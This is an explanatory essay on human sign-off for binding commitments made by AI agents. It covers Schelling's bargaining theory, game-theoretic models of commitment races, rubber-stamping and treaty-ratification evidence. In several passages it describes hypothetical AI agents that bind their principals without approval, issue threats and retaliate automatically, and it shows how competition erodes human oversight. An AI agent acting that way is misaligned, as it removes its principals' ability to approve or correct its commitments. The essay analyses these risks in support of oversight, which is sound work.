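# Human sign-off on binding agreements made by AI agents when rivals act faster

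## What a sign-off rule is and why speed strains it

A sign-off rule requires a person to approve a commitment before an AI agent can make it binding. An AI agent is software, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions for someone as well as answering their questions. Suppose a cable manufacturer uses one to buy copper. At three in the morning, a supplier's agent offers forty tonnes at four per cent below the market price. The offer lapses in thirty seconds, and accepting it would create a contract that the manufacturer cannot cancel. The manufacturer's agent checks the price, the supplier's record and the free warehouse space in two seconds, but it cannot get approval in time because the purchasing manager, who must sign off, is asleep.

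If the agent obeys the rule, the offer lapses, and a competitor whose agent needs no approval may get the copper. The loss is small, but it recurs whenever an offer is shorter than the approval delay, the time between an agent's request for approval and the person's answer. Faster software doesn't shorten that delay when the person is asleep. It may even make matters worse, because sellers have little reason to hold an offer open overnight once most buyers can answer in seconds.

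The reason to accept this is that some mistakes are expensive and final. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of a large, irreversible financial transaction, which a user might reasonably refuse to delegate if there were even a small chance of error. The paper leaves open whether an agent should always need its user's approval to form a legal contract.

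### Why it can pay to be unable to back out

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the manufacturer. A binding commitment is a promise, deal or threat that its maker cannot withdraw, or can withdraw only by taking a large loss. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries expect its maker to uphold. A commitment can be binding without being credible, and vice versa.

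Binding yourself can strengthen your position in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the classic explanation. It imagines a buyer who would like to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows that he would go higher, so merely announcing a limit achieves little. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, and must take $16,000 or lose the sale. As Schelling put it, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The tactic fails if the seller does not know about the bet. If she has already bound herself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

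Promises and threats both rely on this power. A promise binds its maker to the other party in the bargain, and a deal needs one whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. The manufacturer's promise to pay has value because the supplier can sue. A threat, as meant here, binds its maker to do something that would hurt both sides unless the other complies. Once the threat has failed, its maker has no reason to carry it out, so it deters only if the other side thinks he will have to. Schelling concluded that a threat should leave as little discretion as possible in carrying it out. A sign-off rule can therefore give a person time to approve a threat before the agent issues it without weakening the threat. Requiring a second approval before the agent carries it out would restore that discretion and weaken the threat.

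Software may be unusually good at making binding commitments. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) treats restrictions built into an AI as commitment devices, assuming the other side can identify the system it is dealing with. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), suggests that advanced AIs might make kinds of credible commitments that people cannot. After one side commits, the other still needs time to confirm it. During this verification lag, two bargainers can bind themselves to incompatible positions. Fast agents may thus fall into a commitment race, described in the online essay *The Commitment Races problem*, in which each side gains by committing first, so both commit too early.

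### Four ways a person can have a say

Sheridan and Verplank's widely cited 1978 scale grades machines by how much they leave to people. Shneiderman (2020) reprints it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* in order to criticise it. At one of the scale's ten levels, the computer acts if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto, and at the one after that, the computer acts and then informs the human. Shneiderman objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. The scale also has no level for a person who decides in advance, which is the only way the manufacturer can get its copper with somebody's actual consent.

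When a person must approve each act, the agent prepares the deal and then stops until the person says yes. Every deal, good or bad, incurs the full approval delay. The person can prevent any deal, because no commitment exists until they approve it and their silence counts as a refusal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking approval for actions that are high-risk, irreversible or costly, while letting agents read files and search the web without approval. This advice is sensible, but it puts the longest wait on the deals that a rival can close for good in the meantime.

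A mandate is approval given in advance, within stated limits, for deals whose exact terms are not yet known. Before going home, the manager might authorise the agent to buy up to fifty tonnes a night, from listed suppliers, at three per cent or more below the market price. The agent could then accept the offer in two seconds. Drafting the limits also takes time, but the manager can do it before an offer arrives. The limits rule out only the problems their author foresaw, so a mandate that omits delivery dates permits the agent to buy copper that arrives next year. Withdrawing the mandate prevents further purchases but does not undo those already made.

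In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), agents that need approval for each act and agents that can act within "a bounded authority envelope" sit at neighbouring levels of autonomy, and a further level covers agents that delegate bounded authority to subordinates. That further level matters for any mandate because limits on one agent are of little use if it can pass the work to another agent without them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists controls for this problem, including narrowing the authority at each handover and checking it again at every privileged action.

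A veto window is a fixed period in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. Its length is known beforehand, so it is easier to plan around than a person's sleep, but silence counts as consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives thirty seconds as an example for medium-risk actions. In the copper purchase, that would take up all the time the offer is open, and the sleeping manager would in effect have let the purchase through. The window must also close before the commitment takes effect. If the agent accepts before the window starts, the manager would have to cancel a contract rather than veto a purchase. If the agent tells the supplier that the acceptance is subject to veto, the supplier may prefer a customer who accepts without conditions.

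Cancelling afterwards does not delay the deal, but if the commitment is irrevocable, it prevents only what would have come next, such as the purchase of another forty tonnes on the same faulty reasoning. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself and how practical it is to roll back, not on who authorised it. Where withdrawal is possible but expensive, the buyer has to negotiate the price of release with a supplier who knows that the buyer wants out. Shavit and colleagues accordingly held that actions people can review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. Even switching an agent off can leave a task half done. In their example, a user stops an agent halfway through arranging a five-person meeting, when it has already sent two of the invitations.

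Only approval of each act fully satisfies a sign-off rule. A mandate satisfies it only in part, because the person approves a class of deals without having seen any of them. A veto window or a right of cancellation lets the agent bind its principal without anyone's approval, so an organisation that replaces approval with either one has given up the rule, even if it still calls the arrangement sign-off.

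### Three ways the rule can fail

The most familiar failure is rubber-stamping, or approving requests without examining them. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Another, as Shavit and colleagues noted, is that someone with many decisions to approve must make each one quickly. A manager who gives an hour a day to two hundred requests has eighteen seconds for each.

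Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to discount contrary evidence from other sources. It is a separate problem and can affect even the first request of the day. Suppose the manager is awake and sees a recommendation to accept forty tonnes at a discount, but a colleague's email from that afternoon warns that the supplier has been shipping late. Someone working out the purchase from scratch would probably weigh the email, but someone who starts from the recommendation may never consider it, because the checking already seems complete. Even diligent, intelligent people can do this, since trusting suggestions that are usually right saves effort on most days, though it causes harm when a suggestion is wrong. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and therefore fail to notice the machine's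 mistakes. In time, reviewers may also lose the skill to check. A short deadline makes all this worse, because an independent check is the first step they skip.

Competition can also lead the organisation to drop the rule. Shavit and colleagues imagined a software company which thinks that its competitor lets agents write code without human supervision, although the code occasionally contains serious security flaws. The company does the same for fear of losing customers, the competitor has the same fear, and both end up with vulnerable products although each would have preferred to go slower. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, so developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. But this also means that an organisation can give up sign-off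 just by changing a setting, perhaps without meaning to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* allows for approval thresholds that a system learns from its user's behaviour, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. If the same mechanism were extended to purchases, and the user routinely approved them without checking, the sign-off rule would lapse without anybody having decided to end it.

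The manufacturer can also lose when everyone follows the rule, because a manager who reads the request carefully may answer too late. It may lose the deal, or the other side may commit itself first to a price or a threat. The manufacturer is then left with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid a loss to both sides. A party in that position usually gives way.

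Schelling's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the slower side must lose. In one version of the house sale, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this and has not already committed herself to a higher price, the buyer wins because nobody can reach the board to raise the limit. But Schelling's agent can still close at $16,000 on the spot. The copper agent, which needs approval for each act, cannot close at any price until a person responds, and this is a much weaker position against a supplier with other customers. Whether a need for approval helps or hurts seems to depend on what the agent can still do while the person is away, and on whether the other side can see the agent's limits.

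These failures need separate treatment because fixing one can cause another. When requests exceed what reviewers can handle, Reid and colleagues suggest that the system add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The first two protect scrutiny by slowing the process, and a company that needs to keep pace with rivals may drop the rule instead. Rubber-stamping is also harder to notice than lost deals, which show up in sales figures. It can go on for a long time with no visible harm, which is why Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch.

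A model of two AI bargainers, one of which must wait for a person's approval, can show when the slower one loses and by how much. Treaty ratification tests Schelling's suggestion that a negotiator may gain from needing somebody else's consent. Stock trading tests whether approval of each act can survive once competitors trade faster than a person can read, and shows what replaces it if it can't. Nuclear launch tests whether states will keep a decision for people even when minutes count. That would make it a reserved class, a kind of commitment that only a person may make, however harmful the delay. The use of coding agents tests whether people examine what they approve, and the use of purchasing agents tests whether a mandate given in advance can replace approval from a manager who is asleep.

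## Two AI bargainers, one of which must wait for a person

### Why agents might race to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that some agents have reason to race to commit first. These agents choose each action purely for its expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face the choice. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, because by then resisting would leave them worse off. Whichever agent commits first can therefore influence what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, since the other can now only swerve or crash, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

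Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may commit too early and crash. All of them would gain if everyone learned more first, but each gains individually by committing while it still knows little. In the essay's example, two AIs resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different textbook formulas for a fair split, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other, and when they meet years later they end up in all-out war.

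Kokotajlo also considers the objection that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that a programmer can alter software to carry out a threat that a person would abandon, and that concern for reputation may restrain AIs less than it restrains people. Kokotajlo held these claims weakly and was not certain that the problem was big.

In this argument, a side commits first if the other side has learned of its commitment by the time it makes its own choice. This does not have to mean committing earlier by the clock. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60 per cent of it. Because each needs some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before either finds out, and the two demands cannot both be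 met.

An agent could try to avoid this by committing to 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would solve the problem. Each AI may reason that a rival that sees the escape clause will exploit it by demanding more, and may therefore keep its commitment unconditional.

### The bargain without a sign-off rule

A small model shows how much this costs. Suppose the cable manufacturer's agent and the supplier's agent are dividing a gain of 100 from a long-term copper contract. Each can bind itself to accept no less than 60 or stay free, and they choose before either can see the other's choice. If only one binds itself, the other accepts the remaining 40 because the alternative is no deal. If both do, there is no deal and each gets 0. If neither does, each gets 50.

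Let p be the probability that the supplier's agent binds itself. Binding itself gets the manufacturer's agent 60 if the supplier's agent is free and nothing otherwise, so it expects 60(1 − p). If it stays free, it expects 40p + 50(1 − p), or 50 − 10p. The two are equal when p is 0.2, so the manufacturer's agent should bind itself if p is below 0.2 and stay free if p is above it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If each agent binds itself with probability 0.2, neither can gain by changing its own odds. This is a mixed equilibrium because the players choose at random. Both agents bind themselves 4 per cent of the time, and that collision destroys the whole 100. The average loss is therefore 4, or 2 for each side, which leaves each with an average payoff of 48.

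The model also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent always binds itself and the other never does. These equilibria waste nothing, but the model doesn't determine which agent gets the 60, and two similar agents meeting for the first time have no obvious way to decide. The mixed equilibrium is therefore the natural guess for how they will behave.

### Adding the rule

Each company now decides, before bargaining, whether to keep a rule that a person must sign off on binding commitments. Approval takes longer than the bargaining, so an agent under the rule cannot commit itself in time, though it can still accept the other side's terms. Each company can see whether the other has kept the rule. In the table below, the manufacturer's payoff comes first.

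| | Supplier keeps the rule | Supplier drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer keeps the rule** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Manufacturer drops the rule** | 60, 40 | 48, 48 |

If both keep the rule, neither agent can bind itself and they split the gain evenly. If only the manufacturer keeps it, the supplier's agent can safely bind itself to 60. If neither keeps it, they are back in the mixed equilibrium with 48 each.

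This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. By dropping the rule, the manufacturer gets 60 instead of 50 if the supplier keeps it, and 48 instead of 40 if the supplier drops it. The supplier faces the same figures. So both drop the rule and get 48 each, when they could have had 50 each by keeping it.

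Each company gains only 2 if both keep the rule, but gives up 8 if it keeps the rule alone. A regulator or trade association that asked companies to keep the rule voluntarily would be asking them to risk 8 to gain 2.

Tallinn and Ngo describe the same pressure without a model in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*. They argue that once an AI makes better strategic decisions than people do, one that doesn't have to consult people and wait for their answers has a speed advantage over more closely supervised competitors. They consider this part of the main argument for expecting developers to build highly autonomous systems. They cite high-frequency trading as a limited precedent, since trading algorithms can carry out only a narrow range of predefined actions. In the model above, the unsupervised agent gets its extra 10 even without making better decisions, because it can bind itself while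 the other agent cannot.

Tallinn and Ngo do not think the outcome is inevitable. They take up Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that races are partly self-fulfilling, because people join them believing that others are racing. They propose building AIs that act only within tasks people have given them and have no lasting goals outside those tasks. Such an AI could still carry out decisions without a person intervening, so the proposal is closer to a mandate than to a sign-off rule. The point about self-fulfilling races does not apply to the table as it stands, because there a company does better by dropping the rule, whatever it believes about its rival.

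Beliefs start to matter if the two companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each keeps the rule until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A company that drops it first gains 10 once and loses 2 on every later deal, so keeping the rule is worthwhile only if the company expects more than five further deals, or puts enough weight on the future. A purchasing relationship could easily meet that condition, but a contest over a single large prize would not. A known final deal is also a problem, because nobody can punish a defection in it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play repeated games with a fixed end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth of ten rounds but never in the last, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent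 of the time.

### Larger demands and worse conflicts

The figures 60 and 0 are only examples. Let h be the demand to which an agent can bind itself and c what each side gets if both do so. Assume that h is above 50 and that conflict is worse than giving in, so c is below 100 − h. If the rival binds itself with probability q, binding yourself brings (1 − q)h + qc on average, and staying free brings q(100 − h) + (1 − q)50. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

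q = (h − 50)/(50 − c)

With h at 60 and c at 0, this is 10/50, or 0.2 as before. Each side's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is 50 − q(h − 50). A company that is the only one to keep the rule gets 100 − h, or 50 − (h − 50). Because q is below 1, the equilibrium payoff is higher, so the dilemma remains for any demand and conflict payoff within these limits.

Larger demands make the rule more valuable to both sides. With h at 80 and c still at 0, each agent binds itself with probability 0.6, they collide 36 per cent of the time, and each side expects 32. If both companies kept the rule, each would get 18 more than that. But a company that kept it when its rival did not would get only 20 in total.

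A worse conflict has the opposite effect. Suppose h is 60 again but a collision costs each side 950, as it might if the agents had made threats that they then had to carry out. By the formula, each agent now binds itself with a probability of only 0.01, so the agents collide once in ten thousand bargains and each side expects 49.9. The rule then seems hardly worth having, but this holds only if the agents respond to the higher stakes by cutting that probability from 0.2 to 0.01. If they kept it at 0.2, each side's expected payoff would fall to 10. The case for sign-off on the most dangerous commitments therefore rests largely on doubt that agents will become as careful as the equilibrium requires.

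The formula is also relevant to attempts to make conflict less destructive. DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, study safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two agents might agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the model, this raises c. If c goes from 0 to 30 and the agents still bind themselves with probability 0.2, each side expects 49.2, up from 48. But if they adjust to the milder conflict, they bind themselves half the time and each side expects only 45. DiGiovanni discusses a similar danger, that agents may demand more because they expect conflict to be less costly. The research agenda therefore considers requiring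 each agent to keep its demands the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the scheme.

Keeping the rule alone is an advantage in one situation, when the rival binds itself with some probability r whatever you do, and r is above q. A rival might behave this way because someone configured its agent badly or because it ignores its counterparts. Against a supplier whose agent binds itself half the time whatever the manufacturer does, a manufacturer with a sign-off rule expects 45, while one whose agent always binds itself expects 30. The table gives the opposite result because the supplier there responds to the manufacturer. It binds itself less often when the manufacturer's agent might do the same, and a manufacturer that keeps the rule gives up that deterrent.

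Even then, the rule helps a company only if its agent might misjudge the rival and commit itself when it shouldn't. An agent with good judgment would avoid that commitment even without the rule.

### Why a slower pace helps

So far, the agents have chosen without seeing each other's choice. In practice, one usually commits first, and the outcome depends on whether the other can verify that commitment before making its own. Suppose that both agents intend to bind themselves to 60 within a window of length W, and that the verification lag is L. If one commits more than L before the other, the later agent sees the commitment and settles for 40. If they commit less than L apart, neither sees the other's commitment in time, and both sides get nothing.

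Assume that each moment in the window is equally likely and that the two are independent. One can picture every pair of moments as a point in a square with sides of length W. The commitments avoid crossing only in two triangles at opposite corners, where the moments differ by more than L. Together the triangles have an area of (W − L)², out of W² for the whole square. The probability that the commitments cross is therefore

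1 − (1 − L/W)²

If verifying a commitment takes one minute and both agents act within a ten-minute window, their commitments cross 19 per cent of the time. If the window is a day, they cross about 0.14 per cent of the time. Each agent is equally likely to commit first or second, so each side's expected payoff is 40.5 in the ten-minute window and about 49.9 in the day-long one.

A sign-off rule that both sides follow can lengthen the window in this way, because people take hours to answer where software would take seconds. The delay gives one side time to find out about the other. This benefit is separate from the one in the table, where the rule stopped the agents from binding themselves at all. Here both may bind themselves once a person agrees.

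The benefit depends on the ratio of the lag to the window. If the rule also requires a person to verify the other side's commitment, and that takes a tenth of a day, the probability goes back to 19 per cent. The assumption of random timing is also optimistic, because racing agents would try to commit as early as possible, so their commitments would bunch at the start of any window. Approval by people can cause bunching too. If both managers get to their desks at nine and sign whatever came in overnight, the window shrinks from a day to ten minutes. An exchange or an industry body could prevent this by giving the two sides different times to commit, but then the side with the earlier slot would get the 60.

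If only one company is slow, the agents almost never make conflicting commitments, because the fast one commits at once and the slow one has plenty of time to notice. This makes both sides safer, but only the slow one gives anything up for it.

### A rule that covers acceptances too

Under the rule in the table, an agent could still accept an offer without asking anyone. The copper agent from the opening example could not, since its acceptance would have been binding. Extending the rule to acceptances protects the manufacturer from ultimatums with short deadlines, because its agent can't answer them in time. If the supplier's agent binds itself to 60 and gives the manufacturer thirty seconds to agree, the offer lapses while the purchasing manager is asleep and both sides get nothing. A supplier that knows this has no reason to make such an ultimatum, because it could have had 50 by not binding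 itself.

This protection works only against deadlines shorter than the approval delay. If the supplier's agent binds itself to 60 and leaves the offer open until noon, the manager arrives to a choice between 40 and nothing, and takes the 40. The wait does not deter the supplier, because an even split would need the same signature and take just as long. For the manager to hold out for 50, the manufacturer would need a commitment of its own that the supplier already knew about. Treaty ratification raises the question of whether the need for approval can serve as that commitment.

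Immunity to short deadlines also helps little against a supplier with other customers, which doesn't need to make threats because it can sell to a faster buyer. The model leaves out this possibility.

### Whether the other side can check the rule

The manufacturer is immune to short deadlines only if the supplier knows about the sign-off rule. A supplier that doesn't know will set a thirty-second deadline, and both will lose the deal. Verification could also help the two companies out of the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni notes that agents able to verify each other's commitments could each commit to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment. Each company would then commit to keep the sign-off rule only if its rival had made the same commitment. Neither could gain by dropping the rule alone, because the other would no longer have to keep it. Expectations would matter after all,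 as Tallinn and Ngo hoped, because a company that expected its rival to refuse would have no reason to offer the commitment.

It is hard to verify what an AI will do. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, explains that early discussions often assumed AIs could read each other's source code, but real systems are large and opaque even to their developers. An agent could also change something in its surroundings before making itself transparent. *Conditional Recall*, a 2025 paper on commitment devices, adds that an agent's owner may modify its code after the other side has inspected it. Leskelä considers using a much more capable AI as an arbitrator to check the intentions behind commitments, but suspects that running it might cost more than the agreements are worth.

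A sign-off rule may be easier to check than an agent's intentions, because it can operate outside the agent. The two companies could agree, for example, that a commitment counts only if a third party has recorded a named person's signature on it. The supplier would not need to understand how the manufacturer's agent reasons, since the agent could not bind anyone alone. The record would show that someone signed, but not that they had read the commitment. The rule would also not prevent threats that an agent can carry out without a contract, such as by ordering other software to retaliate automatically.

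Verification also carries a risk for a company that is the only one to keep the rule. The supplier in the table binds itself to 60 because it can see that the manufacturer's agent cannot bind itself. If the supplier could not see this, and thought the manufacturer's agent was more than 20 per cent likely to bind itself, it would do better by not binding itself, and the manufacturer would get 50 with its rule intact. The company with the rule would therefore like its rivals to know that its agent cannot accept a sudden ultimatum, but not that its agent cannot issue one. If a single rule covers both, anyone who learns of it will probably realise that the agent can do neither.

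### Whether bargainers would behave as the model predicts

The 48 in the table depends on the agents being in equilibrium, which requires each to have accurate beliefs about what the other is likely to do. DiGiovanni's bargaining model, published in June 2026, does not assume equilibrium. Each agent has a program, or procedure, that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. Time T is the moment when both agents know which program the other has chosen. Before T, they can commit to their programs or to partial constraints on them, open or close channels for learning about each other's commitments, and prepare by thinking or developing new abilities. The programs then settle the bargain, and the agents either split the resource or follow their fallback plans, which may include fighting. Programs can be conditional. For example, one might demand everything if it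 can prove that the other program would give in, and otherwise insist on half.

In that model, an approval delay postpones an agent's commitment but does not require it to look at what its rival has done in the meantime. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why looking can put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose the manufacturer's agent can look up the supplier's program on a server before choosing its own. An agent that looks probably intends to adapt, and an agent that intends to adapt will probably concede. The supplier therefore has an incentive to make its program demand more from anyone who looked. The manufacturer can avoid this by not looking until its manager has approved a program, so the supplier cannot count on getting 60. But if both companies refuse to look, they can lock in incompatible demands and collide, even though a person approved the manufacturer's program.

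This is also why DiGiovanni does not expect experience to correct the agents' beliefs. An agent has a reason to avoid information that would correct them, and its rival's behaviour in earlier, less important bargains may be a poor guide to a large one. Even a modest error can leave both agents with nothing. In the worked model, if each agent thinks the other will bind itself with probability 0.1, it expects 54 from binding itself and 49 from staying free, so both bind themselves and get nothing. An earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the general point that an agent uncertain about the other side may find conflict worth risking beforehand, even though conflict leaves everyone worse off afterwards.

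Language models have a more basic difficulty with the mixed equilibrium, which requires them to act at random with fixed odds. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) asked six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. No model did this reliably without a random number tool, and showing models their previous choices did not solve the problem. The tool improved their performance sharply. Choosing the right odds in a game was harder. In one game, the equilibrium required a player to pick a certain option half the time, however large the player's prize for it. When the prize was largest, models that reasoned first picked that option at least 95 per cent of the time, much as human subjects had in an earlier experiment. Most models remained exploitable even with the tool.

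Foster also warns that people who delegate to the same model may inherit the same strategic biases. This could make collisions more common in the copper negotiation. If both agents run on one model and always make the same choice, binding themselves 20 per cent of the time, they collide in 20 per cent of bargains rather than 4 per cent. Each side then expects 40, which is also what a company gets by keeping the rule against a rival that has dropped it, so a company that knows this gains nothing by dropping the rule once its rival has. The incentive to drop the rule is weaker but remains, because against a rival that keeps it, a company still gets 60 by dropping it and only 50 by keeping it.

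Some other models of commitment predict more conflict than this one. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) describes a 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which attempts to commit sometimes fail and bargainers may also wait. In its only equilibrium, both sides try to claim everything. Models in which everyone knows how much each side would lose by backing down tend to predict no waste, only a change in who gets what. The 4 per cent collision rate therefore depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast.

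Experiments so far have found less aggression than any of these theories would suggest. Affonso tested 25 language models, which newer ones have since replaced. When dividing a sum with each other, they mostly demanded between 32 and 51 per cent, and models that cooperated readily in other games did not demand less. Two demands in that range are nearly always compatible. However, these models were playing standard games, and a purchasing agent told to get the best possible price might well demand more.

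Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students divide 12 euros in pairs, and in some sessions let one or both players bind themselves irrevocably beforehand. A purely selfish player with the sole power to bind herself should have claimed 10 euros, leaving the other player the 2 he would get without a deal. Players with this advantage claimed about 6.4 on average. When both could bind themselves at once, their splits were even closer to equal, and almost every pair reached a deal in the later rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain these results. In the worked model, a claim of 6.4 euros out of 12 corresponds to a demand for about 54 out of 100. A company that was alone in keeping its sign-off rule would get about 4 less than an even split against rivals like these, and 30 less against a rival demanding 80.

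## How treaty ratification can strengthen a negotiator

Diplomats often sign agreements that bind their countries only after a legislature approves them. Approval can take months or years, yet negotiators sometimes treat this sign-off rule as an advantage. The purchasing manager in the copper negotiation gained nothing from having to sign, because 40 was still better than no deal. A legislature, however, may prefer no deal, and if the other country knows this, it has to offer more.

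Schelling applied this reasoning to the United States in the essay on bargaining, which later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If the president is free to make the best deal available, other governments may expect him to concede disputed points rather than let the talks fail. But if a law restricts what he can offer, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, those governments can see that his position is firm. Union leaders can do much the same before wage talks by persuading their members that the employer can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. An employer who had hoped to pay $1.60 then faces negotiators who might lose their positions if they accepted it.

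A law sets a limit beforehand, whereas a legislature looks at a finished deal and may decide it is better than nothing. The Schelling conjecture is political scientists' name for the broader claim that needing approval at home helps a negotiator abroad.

### The deals a legislature would accept

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. Ratification can be a formal vote, such as the US Senate's vote on a treaty, which requires a two-thirds majority. It can also be informal, as when trade unions decide whether to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with foreign lenders.

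A side's win-set is the range of tentative agreements that its constituents would ratify in a yes-or-no vote. They compare the agreement with having none, so the win-set is smaller when they would lose little without one. Putnam therefore expected relatively self-sufficient countries, such as the United States, to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

Suppose two countries are negotiating a trade agreement with a joint gain of 100, which they would split evenly if neither needed approval. The home legislature will ratify only a deal that gives its country at least 65, and the foreign government knows this. An even split would fail and leave both countries with nothing, so the foreign negotiator concedes 65 and keeps 35. A legislature willing to accept 30 would make no difference, since it would ratify the even split anyway.

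Suppose the foreign country also has a legislature, which insists on at least 40. The two minimums add up to 105, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. The deal fails even if both negotiators would have accepted almost any split. Putnam's example is the long negotiation between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. Several tentative agreements were rejected in one capital or the other for domestic reasons before the two countries went to war.

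A deal can also fail because the negotiators misjudge what a legislature will accept. If the home legislature's real minimum is 70 and both negotiators believe it is 65, they sign a deal that the legislature then rejects. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiator meant to keep the promise but could not. This risk limits how much a strict legislature helps a negotiator. A deal that gives a country 65 if its legislature ratifies and nothing if it refuses is better on average than a certain 50 only if the chance of refusal is below 23 per cent.

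### When the advantage disappears in theory

Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, modelled an executive that negotiates a trade agreement and a legislature that must ratify it. When no election is coming, the executive can win concessions from the foreign country by pointing to a hawkish legislature, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. An election makes the executive unsure what the legislature will want. Greater division between executive and legislature then makes ratification more likely to fail and reduces the executive's influence over the foreign country. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected that the model's bargaining rule leaves out some of the compromise one should expect between negotiators.

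Many early models gave only one side a legislature to satisfy. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) gave one to both. In its model, a negotiator with a strict constraint does better than if neither side had one, and the other side does worse, provided that the other side's constraint is only low or medium. If the negotiators lack full information, this advantage can remain, but the result can also reverse, and in one equilibrium the agreement comes so late that both sides lose.

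Voters can create a further problem if they choose leaders based on how they expect them to bargain in future. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) presents a model in which this gives hawkish leaders a bargaining advantage. In the model, the advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would have benefited both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than doves would.

### What happened in European treaty talks

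The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 amended the European Union's rules, and all fifteen member states had to ratify it. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) compares each government's position on 79 proposals with the draft and the final text. It also uses surveys of party supporters to estimate what the decisive party in each national parliament wanted. A government gained if the final text was closer to its position than the draft was. Gains are measured in points, with one point equal to moving a single issue from one extreme to the other.

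The negotiators dropped 39 of the 79 proposals. A government gained about 11.6 points for each policy area in which both it and its parliament preferred the existing rules, and about 5.9 for each area in which only the government did. Governments that liked the existing rules would have benefited from dropped proposals whatever their parliaments thought, so the evidence for Schelling's conjecture is the difference between these figures. Denmark and Germany had fairly similar preferences overall, but Denmark gained more than twice as much. The Danish government needed approval from five-sixths of its parliament or, failing that, in a referendum. The estimates are rough because they cover only fifteen countries and there were no data on which issues each government cared about most.

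Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the same treaty and found that countries with hawkish parliaments and moderate internal divisions tended to do best, while highly divided governments did poorly. They also found some evidence that constraints at home mattered more than the right to propose first. This is encouraging for a slow negotiator, although the right to propose first is a much weaker advantage than the ability to make a binding commitment first.

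The proposed EU constitution allows a closer test, because some governments promised referendums while the negotiations were still going on. Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, compared the 25 member states' gains on the issues that changed in the last stage of the talks. Countries where a referendum was announced or required before the talks ended gained 1.11 points on average, against 0.94 for the others. On the issues that governments considered vital, the referendum countries did slightly worse than the others.

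The pattern is clearer when voters' opinions are included. Hug and Schulz's fitted lines imply that a country with the most sceptical voters in the sample would gain about 2.3 points with a referendum and 1.3 without one. A country with the most supportive voters would lose about 1.2 with a referendum and gain 0.5 without one. Promising a vote that the government would easily win therefore seems to have brought no advantage.

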